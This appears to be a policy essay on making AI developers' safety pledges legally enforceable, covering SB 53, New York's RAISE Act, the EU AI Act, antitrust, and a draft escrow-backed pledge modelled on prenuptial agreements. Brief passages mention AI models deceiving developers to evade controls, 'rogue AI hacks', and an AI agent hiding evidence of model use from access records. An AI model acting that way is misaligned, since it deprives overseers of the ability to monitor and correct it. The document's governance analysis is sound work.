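Giving up profits is not enough to deter a company that expects to escape most of the time. Suppose unsafe testing earns a developer $100 million, and the state has a 40% chance of winning. On average, the developer would surrender $40 million and keep $60 million. To remove that gain, the court would have to add $150 million in penalties whenever the state won, since 40% of $250 million is $100 million. At $5,000 per violation for the two defendants together, that would take 30,000 violations.

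A court order's force does not depend on this calculation, because a company that disobeys is in contempt and a judge can keep increasing the penalties until it complies. Such an order can invalidate a get, which a husband must give willingly, but it does not undermine AI safeguards. A secure test environment protects the public equally well whether OpenAI builds it voluntarily or under a court order.

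A court order can also prevent damage if an attorney general learns of the danger in time. California negotiated 21 days' notice of a change in who controls OpenAI, which gives it time to ask a judge to block the change. The state did not negotiate similar notice for the release of a dangerous model or the start of a dangerous test.

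## Laws that hold a developer to its own safety plan

California's 2025 agreement with OpenAI covers one company and mostly concerns who controls it. A month earlier, the state adopted a more general law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). Under SB 53, each large developer writes its own safety framework, and the state can fine any developer that doesn't follow its own framework.

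A wife with a prenuptial agreement can go to a civil court if her husband ignores the beth din, and SB 53 comes close to making a developer's safety framework enforceable in the same way. But the developer writes its own framework, while the husband signs a form that rabbis drafted to protect wives.

### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) places its main duties on large frontier developers. These are companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

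Each of these companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and "comply with" it. A risk is catastrophic if a model could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the company's thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its use of outside evaluators and its security for unreleased weights.

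A developer must review its framework at least once a year and can amend it at any time. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

Fines depend on severity, up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for them. Outsiders can read a framework but can't see whether engineers follow it, so the attorney general may depend on employees for evidence. The law bars developers from retaliating against staff who manage these risks and report a violation.

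*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, explains that California lets companies design their own safeguards because they have much of the relevant expertise and because AI changes so fast that early rules may turn out to be bad ones. The law also makes companies disclose their evidence and gives government bodies the means to check it.

Before SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, California could not fine a developer just for departing from its own safety framework. The law added an outside party to enforce the framework, a judge to hear the case and the power to collect a fine, none of which a framework has by itself.

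### New York and Europe

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version the legislature first passed would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after the legislature's leaders agreed to bring it closer to SB 53. The amended act drops the ban and cuts the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. It is stricter than SB 53 on reporting incidents, giving developers 72 hours instead of 15 days.

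Both laws reserve their main duties for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Anthropic's chief executive has praised this threshold for sparing smaller firms, according to Frazier (2026), in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults*. Under SB 53, a smaller company that trains a model above the compute threshold must still publish a basic report on each new model, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, although the law's fines apply only to large developers. Illinois has also enacted a law on frontier AI. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares the three states, considers mandatory transparency the right place to start because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

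European Union law imposes safety duties on developers directly, and a developer's promise is one way of meeting them. Since August 2025, the AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. A code of practice published in July 2025 explains how to do so. Developers that sign the code can use it to show that they comply with the Act, while those that refuse have the same duties but must prove compliance another way. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

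Signatories still write their own frameworks, but the code requires each framework to define measurable tiers of risk based on what a model can do. Developers must also send each update, unredacted, to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator. A company that left the code would still be bound by the underlying duty in the Act.

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself, order a developer to reduce a risk, and take a model off the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must take a developer's commitments under the code into account when it sets the fine. By early December it had held these powers for only four months, probably too little time to investigate a developer, hear its defence and fine it.

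| | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^25 operations, but the Commission can add other models |
| Revenue threshold for the main duties | $500 million | $500 million | None |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
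| Who enforces it | California's attorney general | New York's attorney general | The European Commission |
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |

### Broken promises as deception

Consumer-protection law may cover promises that a company leaves out of its legal framework. The FTC can act against a company whose statements are likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. It has often done so over privacy policies, which companies also write themselves.

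One of its early cases concerned Gateway Learning, which sold the reading program Hooked on Phonics and had promised not to share customers' personal information without their consent. The company rented the information to marketers anyway, then rewrote its policy to allow this and applied the new version to data it had already collected. In 2004 the FTC charged it over both the broken promise and the retroactive change. Gateway settled and gave up the $4,608 it had earned from the rentals.

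Gateway's customers had handed over their data under the old policy, so it was easy to identify who had relied on it. It is harder to say who relied on Anthropic's promise to pause. Someone who subscribed to Claude in 2025 may have liked the promise, but its withdrawal put them in no more danger than anyone else. Anthropic also announced the change openly. A regulator would probably have to show that the company never meant to keep the promise, or broke it while it was still in force.

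The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deception. It has to obtain an order, and can then seek penalties if the company violates the order. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion in 2019 because the FTC said it had violated a 2012 privacy order.

State law can be tougher. California's Unfair Competition Law, one basis of the state's suit against OpenAI, allows penalties for a first violation. It also forbids "unlawful" business practices, so the attorney general might use it to get a court order against a developer that violates SB 53, which itself provides only for fines in such cases. But private plaintiffs can sue under the Unfair Competition Law only if they have lost money or property, which rules out most of the people a safety promise is meant to protect.

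SB 53 also bars large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow their frameworks. The state does not have to find a consumer who was misled. However, the ban exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, so it would often excuse an honest mistake about a model's abilities.

### Promising less

A developer can promise less to avoid fines. SB 53 sets no particular standards for what companies disclose, as an analysis for the California Assembly points out. The law only requires them to explain "whether and how" they deal with catastrophic risks.

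Ayobami (2025), in *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, uses Meta's framework at the time to show how vague these documents can be. It rated a model's risk "high" if the model provided "significant uplift" towards a catastrophe, and "critical" if it would "uniquely enable" one. To prove that Meta had misclassified a model, the state would need to show that the uplift was "significant", a term Meta had chosen and left largely undefined. A numerical limit would be much easier to enforce, so a cautious company lawyer has a reason to remove it.

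Ayobami proposes that regulators define each level of risk by listing tasks that a model at that level can do, and specify what the developer must do in response. The paper's precedent is bank stress tests, which assess whether a bank could survive a recession. Before the 2008 financial crisis, American banks designed their own scenarios. Afterwards, the Federal Reserve supplied standard ones, though banks could still use their own models to estimate losses.

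A company can also put its more ambitious promises in a document separate from the one the law requires. In December 2025 Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and continued to describe its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. If Anthropic broke a promise that appeared only in the policy, the attorney general would probably have to argue deception rather than a breach of SB 53's duty to comply.

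The rule on amendments is weak too. Suppose a developer's framework says it will not release a model until outsiders have tested it for biological risks. The company drops this requirement on May 1, releases an untested model on May 2, and publishes the new framework with its reasons on May 30. The statute doesn't specify whether the old promise still applied on May 2. A judge might hold that it did, because the law requires the developer to comply with its published framework. But the company could have avoided this problem by publishing the change on May 1. Anthropic's withdrawal of its promise to pause would have satisfied the rule, since the company published the new policy and its reasons at the time. Mandatory explanations at least make it harder to weaken a safeguard quietly.

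### What a million dollars buys

Legislators reduced the maximum fine in SB 53 from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis published by the California Legislature. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. The maximum fine equals about 13 minutes of spending at that rate.

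Suppose a developer skips a promised test, releases its model three weeks early and earns an extra $60 million. If the state has a 50% chance of winning, each violation costs the developer an expected $500,000 at most. The state would have to charge more than 120 violations to make the breach unprofitable. SB 53 has no rule for counting violations, and even if a judge counted each day of the three weeks separately, there would be only 21. The prenuptial agreement avoids this uncertainty by setting the debt per day.

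The lawsuit might harm the developer more than the fine would. A judgment that a company ignored its own safety plan would be embarrassing, and people injured by the model could cite it in their own suits. This is a real deterrent, but its strength depends little on the size of the fine.

### Models below the threshold

Compute is an attractive trigger because it is easier to measure than a model's abilities, and a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts. Its weakness is that developers keep learning to build better models with less compute.

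This has already happened at Anthropic. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) states that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 operations. Anthropic also said that many used "considerably less," as quoted in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong.

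SB 53 counts the computing power used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. Anthropic's figure also includes those later stages, according to a clarification by its co-founder Sam McCandlish that backslashN links to. The two figures are therefore comparable, and most of those Claude models seem to fall outside the law's definition of a frontier model.

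Anthropic is probably still covered by SB 53, because a single model above the threshold is enough. In a reply to the post, Vladimir Nesov guesses that the company's largest models, Mythos and Fable, exceeded it. But the law requires frameworks and release reports only for models above the threshold. Anthropic usually publishes reports on its smaller models too, and could stop without violating the law.

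Nesov also guesses that new techniques in 2026 reduced the compute needed for a given level of ability by a factor of about three. A model that once took 3 × 10^26 operations would then need about 10^26. If its developer used slightly less, the model would be just as dangerous but exempt. A company that trained only such models would not be a frontier developer, however high its revenue.

California can't fix this quickly. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that earlier drafts let the attorney general update the definitions by regulation. Under the final law, the Department of Technology sends the Legislature recommendations each year, the first by January 1, 2027, and the Legislature decides whether to act. The California Assembly (2025) lists this among the changes made to answer the bill's opponents, along with removing a requirement for independent audits starting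 in 2030 and raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million.

The EU's threshold of 10^25 operations is ten times lower, and the Commission can also designate a model below it because of the model's abilities or reach. Ayobami similarly recommends that regulators decide case by case for models between 10^24 and 10^26 operations. Developers would be less certain whether the law applied to them, but they would gain less by staying just under a fixed threshold.

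Another possible trigger is pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that companies adopt common limits based partly on loss, and cross each one only after they had become better at understanding and monitoring their models. Loss reflects improvements in training methods that a compute threshold misses. But, as Kaplan points out, it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. Two models with the same loss could therefore pose quite different risks. A state that used loss as a legal trigger would also need a way to check the developer's measurement.

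### An incident the law did not cover

SB 53's reporting requirement also has a gap. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the state did not consider the attack on Hugging Face serious enough to require a report.

The definitions suggest why. Developers must report stolen or altered weights and loss of control of a model only if they lead to death or injury, and must report other harm only if it results from a catastrophic risk. Nobody is known to have been hurt at Hugging Face, and the damage was presumably far below $1 billion. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Before passing the bill, the Legislature narrowed some of these categories to incidents that caused harm, which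 makes the reports much less useful as warnings.

In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had originally opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The request may have been partly public relations, but a company that fears being undercut also has good reason to want rules that bind its competitors, and a private pledge can't bind them.

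In November, California published recommendations that go much further. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) proposes that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. Officials could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap the use of AI to design its own successors. Newsom has also told state agencies to move faster on two recently signed laws, one on organizations that assess AI systems and the other on a registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence.

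Baseline standards would address vague frameworks because developers would no longer write all the terms, just as couples who use the Beth Din of America's standard form do not write all of theirs. The standards are still only recommendations, and Newsom is about to leave office. His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026).

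### Congress and the states

Congress could override these laws, as Ontario's legislature overrode prenuptial agreements that relied on religious arbitration. Under its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it.

Opponents of state AI laws have already tried to stop them. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the task force would have to persuade judges that each law it challenged conflicted with federal law or the Constitution.

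The main proposals in Congress in early December 2026 would leave stricter state laws in place. *The strongest AI bills yet*, an article in Transformer, describes three, none of which has become law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, while Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

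The third, the SAFE AI Act, is a discussion draft that would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Depending on how Congress worded it, accident victims might gain a claim that neither SB 53 nor a private contract offers them. The draft would also place government evaluators inside AI companies to do work like METR's at Anthropic, except that the company presumably could not tell them to leave. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

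## Writing an AI safety pledge like the prenuptial agreement, and where it fails

A developer could bind itself now, without waiting for Congress, by signing a contract to pay if it broke its word. No frontier developer seems to have done this, but the prenuptial agreement offers a model. Anthropic's 14-day waiting period is a good promise to try it on, because it is short and a breach can be measured in days.

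### A draft pledge

Suppose a developer makes the promise to a nonprofit that tests AI models. In plain words, they might agree on these terms:

1. Whenever the developer trains a model that outperforms its best existing one, it will wait 14 days before using the new model in research meant to make later models more capable. The nonprofit will test the model during the wait.
2. The 14 days start when the developer sends the nonprofit a dated notice that all training is over, including the refinement that follows pretraining. Capabilities research before the notice is also a breach.
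3. The developer keeps complete records of who uses the model and for what, and the nonprofit can read them.
4. Three arbitrators, whom both sides name when they sign, decide whether the developer broke the promise. They can rule without a side that stays away.
5. The developer owes a fixed sum for each day of breach. A bank holds the full amount in escrow from before the end of training and pays it out on the arbitrators' instructions.
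6. The developer cannot change or end the agreement without the nonprofit's written consent.

Most of this design comes from the prenuptial agreement. The dated notice resembles the wife's notarized letter, and the arbitrators take the place of the beth din. The nonprofit's testing gives the developer something in return for its pledge, as a contract normally requires.

Escrow is the main addition. In *Esther L.*, the beth din could hold the husband's money only because his wife happened to owe him some. Escrow also keeps the money away from whoever judges the breach. *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* (Nardo, 2025) discussed how people could make promises to AI systems, which cannot go to court, by relying on trusted individuals to carry them out. A commenter suggested giving the money to an escrow agent and letting those individuals decide only whether the conditions had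 been met, so they would not be tempted to keep it. The commenter also noted that people are less willing to promise if they must put up the money at once.

### Who should be the other party?

The other party needs a lasting reason to enforce the promise and, because of the penalty rule, must also lose something when the developer breaks it. A rival developer meets both conditions. It understands the technology and could lose customers to a company that used its newest model early. But competitors who sign a contract to slow down risk an antitrust suit.

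US antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists an agreed pause as one way AI companies could cooperate. It also lists restrictions on output among the antitrust problems that cooperation raises. Felstead adds that the possibility of a suit can deter companies even if they would win.

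Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini filed such a suit on September 18, 2026, alleging that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI had agreed to slow down (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The alleged agreement consists largely of Amodei's essay of September 12 and the approving replies that leaders of the other three companies posted the same day. The plaintiffs also cite a July statement about the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" AI development. The wording matches *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), in which 1,171 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support ways of pacing the whole frontier.

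The suit may well fail, since agreeing with an essay is very different from signing a contract. But a signed pledge between two rivals would give future plaintiffs much better evidence. The subscribers do not object to a company slowing down on its own, so one developer's promise to a nonprofit should be safe from this complaint.

Safety might not work as a defence either. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), engineers who refused to compete on price argued that low bids would lead to dangerous structures, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument. An expert quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thinks the case arguably bars regulators from weighing safety against competition at all. Most of the panel's experts opposed a special exemption for AI but wanted official guidance, such as business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells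 companies whether it would challenge a proposed agreement. The Chamber's *The Prompt* (2026) reports that the department and the FTC were already revising their 2000 guidelines on cooperation between competitors.

The politics of an antitrust exemption are unfavorable. Amodei asked only for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations," but Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies sought a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to one. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* describes similar doubts from Andrew Ferguson, whose agency would help write any guidance. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*,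 the antitrust lawyer Miller argues that companies have more room to cooperate on safety than this debate suggests. He may be right about shared testing, but a contract to delay research is a harder case.

Customers are a poor choice for a different reason. They usually lose nothing when a developer skips a waiting period, and they may get a better model sooner. The subscribers sued because they thought a slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable.

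An insurer that covers the developer's liability is more promising. It loses money if there is an accident, it has experience inspecting clients, and it can offer a lower premium in return for the promise. But an insurer has no financial reason to worry about damage beyond its policy limit, and the damage from the worst AI accidents could far exceed any limit.

A government has lawyers and can fine a developer without proving a loss if a statute sets the amount. But its priorities change with elections, and it may want the developer to hurry.

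An AI safety nonprofit is the least likely to want the pledge broken. But it would lose little money from a breach, and its directors might ignore one to protect their access to the company. It may be best for the company to sign with both a nonprofit and an insurer. Either could enforce the pledge, but both would have to consent to any change. The insurer could show a financial loss, and the nonprofit would care about harm that the policy doesn't cover.

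### A race with pledges

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) uses a mathematical model to study whether rivals would keep promises like this if breaking them were penalized. In the model, pairs of developers race for a large prize. In each round, a developer either takes safety precautions, which cost money, or skips them and moves faster. A developer that skips them risks a disaster in which it loses everything it has gained.

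In their main example, the race takes 100 steps, the prize is worth 10,000, and an unsafe developer moves 1.5 times as fast as a safe one. If the chance of disaster is 50%, their formulas give a developer these average payoffs per round:

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is safe | 51 | 0.6 |
| Developer is unsafe | 76.2 | 38.5 |

Each developer does better by skipping precautions, whatever its rival does, but both would do better if both took them. With these numbers, individual and joint interests conflict when the chance of disaster is between about 33% and 78%. Below that range, both developers do better by taking the risk, and above it they tend to choose safety even without a pledge.

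Han and colleagues then let the developers promise each other to be safe. The promise takes effect only if both make it. If one breaks the promise, the other can slow it down but loses some speed itself, or an outside institution can slow it down. Nobody punishes a developer that never promised. Over time, developers copy the strategies that earn the most.

In the lower part of the conflict range, the winning strategy was to sign, keep the promise and punish signers who broke it. Developers using this strategy developed safely only with fellow signers and took risks against everyone else, so a rival could not exploit them by refusing to sign. At low risk, most developers declined to sign and developed unsafely, which in this model is also best for them collectively. Punishing all unsafe development, whether or not the developer had signed, would have suppressed that useful risk-taking. But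 if punishing a cheat slowed the punisher as much as the cheat, some developers signed and then cheated.

The result supports pledges with sanctions, but it relies on the generous assumptions that a signer always notices a breach and can respond in the next round. The model's sanction also slows the cheat directly, from a speed of 1.5 to 0.5 in the main example, whereas a company with plenty of cash can pay a fine without slowing down. A pledge could imitate the model by making a violator wait, for example, two days for every day of breach.

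The two-player race is a bigger simplification. In the model, a developer can be careful when racing a rival that signed and reckless when racing one that did not. A real developer competes with all its rivals at once, using the same AI systems, so a single holdout might make every signer reckless. Han and colleagues expect similar results with more players but leave pledges among larger groups to future work.

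A disaster in the model also harms only the developer that took the risk. The race game in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) allows more than two companies, but an unlucky company still loses only its own winnings. If the calculation included harm to the public, safety would be the better joint outcome even at risks far below 33%.

An outside body might improve the odds. *Evolution of Coordination Through Institutional Incentives* (2025) models a third party that organizes commitments between firms for a fee and can reward those that comply and punish those that don't. A nonprofit could do something similar by certifying each waiting period a developer completes, and the developer could advertise the certification to customers and recruits.

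### How large the payment must be

Suppose, for illustration, that using a new model two weeks early would gain a developer $500 million, and that the nonprofit has a 30% chance of proving the breach and collecting. For the breach to be unprofitable, 0.3 times the total payment must exceed $500 million, so the total must be more than about $1.67 billion, or $119 million for each of the 14 days. That is slightly more than Anthropic spent per day on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

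Better evidence lowers the price considerably:

| Chance of collecting | Total for 14 days | Per day |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | $1.67 billion | $119 million |
| 50% | $1 billion | $71 million |
| 80% | $625 million | $45 million |
| 100% | $500 million | $36 million |

A flat daily rate fails if most of the gain comes early. A husband who withholds a get gains nothing until his wife gives in, but a developer might learn most of what it wants in a weekend. Suppose $400 million of the $500 million gain came in the first two days. A developer that stopped then would expect to pay only 0.3 × 2 × $119 million, or about $71 million. To deter it, the contract would have to make at least $1.33 billion payable within those two days.

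### Would a court call it a penalty?

If the only other party were a nonprofit, a court probably would. The nonprofit might have wasted some money on tests, but nothing close to $119 million a day. A single day of breach would bring in more than METR's donors committed over six months, which was about $71 million.

An insurer could justify a larger sum. Suppose it covers the developer for $20 billion, and a breach raises the chance of a claim for the full amount by one percentage point. The breach then adds $200 million to the insurer's expected loss. It would have to raise that chance by more than eight points to justify $1.67 billion. Nobody can estimate such a figure with confidence. That helps the drafter a little, because courts allow more latitude when a loss is hard to prove.

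The rabbis solved a similar problem by basing the payment on the support a husband would owe his wife anyway. An AI pledge might instead require the developer to pay a daily fee for outside testing whenever it uses a model that the testers have not finished examining. A fee of $1 million a day might look reasonable, but with a 30% chance of collection, the developer's expected cost over 14 days would be $4.2 million, compared with a gain of $500 million. A fee large enough to deter the developer would no longer look like the cost of testing. The prenuptial agreement has the same problem with very rich husbands.

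Arbitration offers a partial way around the rule. The contract can let the arbitrators decide whether the sum is a penalty, as the prenuptial agreement leaves challenges to the beth din. If they uphold the sum, a court usually could not refuse to confirm the award merely because they had misapplied the penalty rule. The drafters should also describe the sum as compensation and avoid mentioning deterrence in the contract, as Willig did for religious reasons.

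### Escrow, bonds and shares

Escrow makes the money easier to collect but does not make the sum lawful. In *Lind*, the seller already held the buyer's $250,000 and still had to return it. The developer should be able to afford the deposit. Leaving $1.67 billion idle for a month when it could have earned 5% a year would cost about $7 million per model. Directors could probably defend that as an ordinary business decision, for instance because it reassured customers or lowered the insurance premium.

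In a bond, a separate company called a surety promises to pay if the developer doesn't, and then recovers the money from the developer. The developer keeps its cash, and the surety has a reason to check on the developer. But a surety can usually raise the same defences as its client, so if the sum is an unenforceable penalty against the developer, it generally couldn't be collected from the surety either.

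A transfer of shares would be more unusual. When it signs the pledge, the developer could issue a trustee restricted shares that carry no votes or dividends but become ordinary shares if the arbitrators find a breach. This seems safer than a promise to issue shares later, because the trustee already owns the shares and a new board cannot simply refuse to hand them over.

In a company worth $1 trillion, however, $1.67 billion is only about 0.17% of the shares, and the managers who decide to break the promise would bear little of the loss. A transfer large enough to change who controls the company would deter them more, but it would also badly hurt investors over a two-week breach, and a judge might look for a reason not to enforce it. The trustee would also have a conflict of interest, because a trustee holding billions of dollars in a developer's shares gains when the developer pulls ahead,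 and might be easily persuaded that a particular breach was harmless.

Shares may be more useful for protecting the waiting period from repeal. A company can write the waiting period into its charter and create a special class of shares whose holder must consent to any change in that clause. A safety nonprofit could then block a repeal with a single share. OpenAI's nonprofit already holds special shares, which let it appoint the company's directors. Anthropic's directors could defend such a clause more easily than an ordinary company's board, because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation and they may weigh the public interest against profit. The arrangement would fail if the safety nonprofit's own board agreed to the repeal.

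### The people a breach would hurt

In a prenuptial dispute, the person who is harmed can sue. But if a developer rushed out a dangerous model that disabled hospitals in Brazil, the patients would have no rights under a contract between the developer and an American nonprofit.

The contract could name the public as an intended beneficiary, which might give injured people a right to sue. Few developers would sign it, since they would face claims from anyone on Earth. Charity law offers a more realistic fix. State attorneys general supervise charities, as Delaware's and California's did with OpenAI. If the nonprofit held its claim against the developer as a charitable asset, an attorney general could object if its directors gave up the claim in exchange for access or donations.

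The parties could also direct the payments to a fund for people harmed by AI. This would address the suspicion that the nonprofit's evaluators were looking for breaches to pay their own salaries. But the developer would owe $1.67 billion whether the breach hurt nobody or killed thousands. Only liability law, such as the SAFE AI Act's sponsors propose, could make the developer pay more for greater harm. The payments would also be harder to defend as compensation for the nonprofit if they went to other people.

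### Proving what the developer did

It is usually clear whether a husband has given a get, but the first term of the draft pledge, like Anthropic's own promise, depends on the purpose of the research, which a developer could dispute for months.

The prenuptial agreement avoids questions of motive because the husband owes the money no matter who caused the separation. A better AI pledge would likewise restrict who can use the model instead of what they use it for. For 14 days, only a named safety team and outside evaluators could use it, and a single session by anyone else would be a breach. A day with missing records would also count as a day of breach.

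If this raised the chance of collecting from 30% to 80%, the necessary payment would fall from $119 million a day to $45 million. The rule would also burden the developer more, because its product teams would have to wait along with its researchers. It would also apply to innocent mistakes, such as an engineer opening the wrong model, so the arbitrators would need some power to excuse them, as a beth din has.

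Access records can be incomplete, because somebody could copy the model to a computer that keeps no records, or an AI agent could use it and hide the evidence. The contract could require the developer to let evaluators test its monitoring for such gaps before each waiting period begins.

### When the damage is permanent

A late get still frees the wife, but if a developer breaks a waiting period and later complies, its researchers will still know what they learned. If the new model had helped to design a dangerous successor, the developer would still have that design even after paying $1.67 billion.

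The pledge could let the arbitrators order the developer to discard any code, data or model it produced during the breach. The FTC used this remedy in a 2021 consumer-protection case, when it required Everalbum, the maker of a photo app, to delete face-recognition algorithms it had built with users' photos without proper consent. Such an order would remove part of what the developer gained from the breach, though it is hard to separate two weeks of research from everything that came after.

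The timing of the promise matters more than the remedy. A waiting period applies before a model has shaped its successor, and usually before its public release, so it is not too late to enforce the pledge. A pledge about releasing model weights would need protection even earlier. For example, the developer could give the nonprofit 30 days' notice so that the arbitrators had time to forbid the release. The draft should also continue the waiting period until the nonprofit finishes its tests, which Anthropic's pledge does not do.

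No payment will deter a developer that expects a catastrophe to bankrupt it anyway, or expects to become powerful enough to ignore the courts. The second possibility is one of the dangers that waiting periods are meant to prevent, though it sounds far-fetched for most companies.

### Rivals who did not sign

Unlike a married couple, an AI developer has competitors. If it keeps its promise, it may lose ground to companies that made none, and it will then be tempted to ask for its release. A 14-day wait sets it back only slightly, but a longer wait makes the problem worse.

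Han and colleagues' successful signers suggest a conditional pledge. Each developer would sign a separate contract with the same nonprofit, and none would take effect until a list of rivals had signed too. But a judge could treat contracts that depend on each other as a single agreement among competitors, with the nonprofit as go-between, so the companies would be wise to ask for a business review letter first. They would also have to decide which rivals to list. Including every serious competitor in China might keep the pledge from ever taking effect, but leaving those competitors out would still give each signer an excuse to quit.

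A pledge could instead take effect at once and allow relief later. OpenAI's framework already has an escape clause of this kind, but OpenAI decides when it applies. Under a contract, the developer would have to convince the arbitrators that a rival's conduct justified relief, and would have to keep waiting until they ruled. The arbitrators might shorten the wait rather than end it. This seems the best available fix because it allows for competition without letting the developer decide whether it deserves relief. However, the developer would remain exposed to that competition until the arbitrators ruled.

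### When a government wants the promise broken

A government may want a new model immediately, whatever the developer has promised. Anthropic's 2026 dispute with the Pentagon gives some idea of the pressure a government could apply, although that dispute was about how the military could use Claude rather than how soon it could use it.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts that Anthropic's terms for the military had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In fall 2025, the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told the company to allow "all lawful uses." Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. On February 24, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave it three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare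 the company a supply-chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

Anthropic refused. Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defense contractors from doing any business with it. On August 27, the court held that this was unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism, though the department remained free to choose another supplier. A month later, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the department's designation, under a different statute, of Anthropic as a risk. Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October, and the case was still open in November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

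Anthropic kept its restrictions even though it stood to lose contracts worth hundreds of millions of dollars or more and no escrow account bound it to keep them. This is good evidence that a company's convictions or reputation can sometimes sustain a costly promise. But a contract with the government would not have made the promise firmer, because the restrictions were already contractual terms for the military's use of Claude, and an amendment lock is useless when the other party demands the amendment.

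A government can override a private contract. If officials used the Defense Production Act to order a developer to deploy a new model immediately, a court would probably excuse the developer from its pledge, since courts rarely make companies pay for obeying the law. The contract should therefore excuse only a formal order, not a threat, and require the developer to tell the nonprofit about the order and challenge it in court. Under such a clause, Hegseth's three-day deadline would not have released a developer from its pledge. The clause could also help a developer resist a threat, because the developer could tell officials that giving in would cost it $119 million a day. The clause could not protect the pledge from a new statute, just as the prenuptial agreement could not protect Canadian wives from Ontario's.

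### What a court can order

An AI pledge is easier to enforce than the prenuptial agreement in one important respect. The rabbis had to rely on a debt because a husband must give a get willingly, and a court order can invalidate it. A developer's pause doesn't have to be voluntary, so a judge can order the developer to stop using the new model and punish its managers for contempt if they disobey.

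An order also avoids much of the trouble with the penalty rule. The contract could set a modest daily sum that covers the nonprofit's and the insurer's real losses, and rely on the threat of contempt for most of the deterrence. American courts generally order a party to perform only if money would be an inadequate remedy. The nonprofit could argue that money is plainly inadequate here, because nobody can calculate how much harm the premature use of a frontier model does to the public. The same uncertainty that makes $1.67 billion hard to justify would then help the nonprofit's case.

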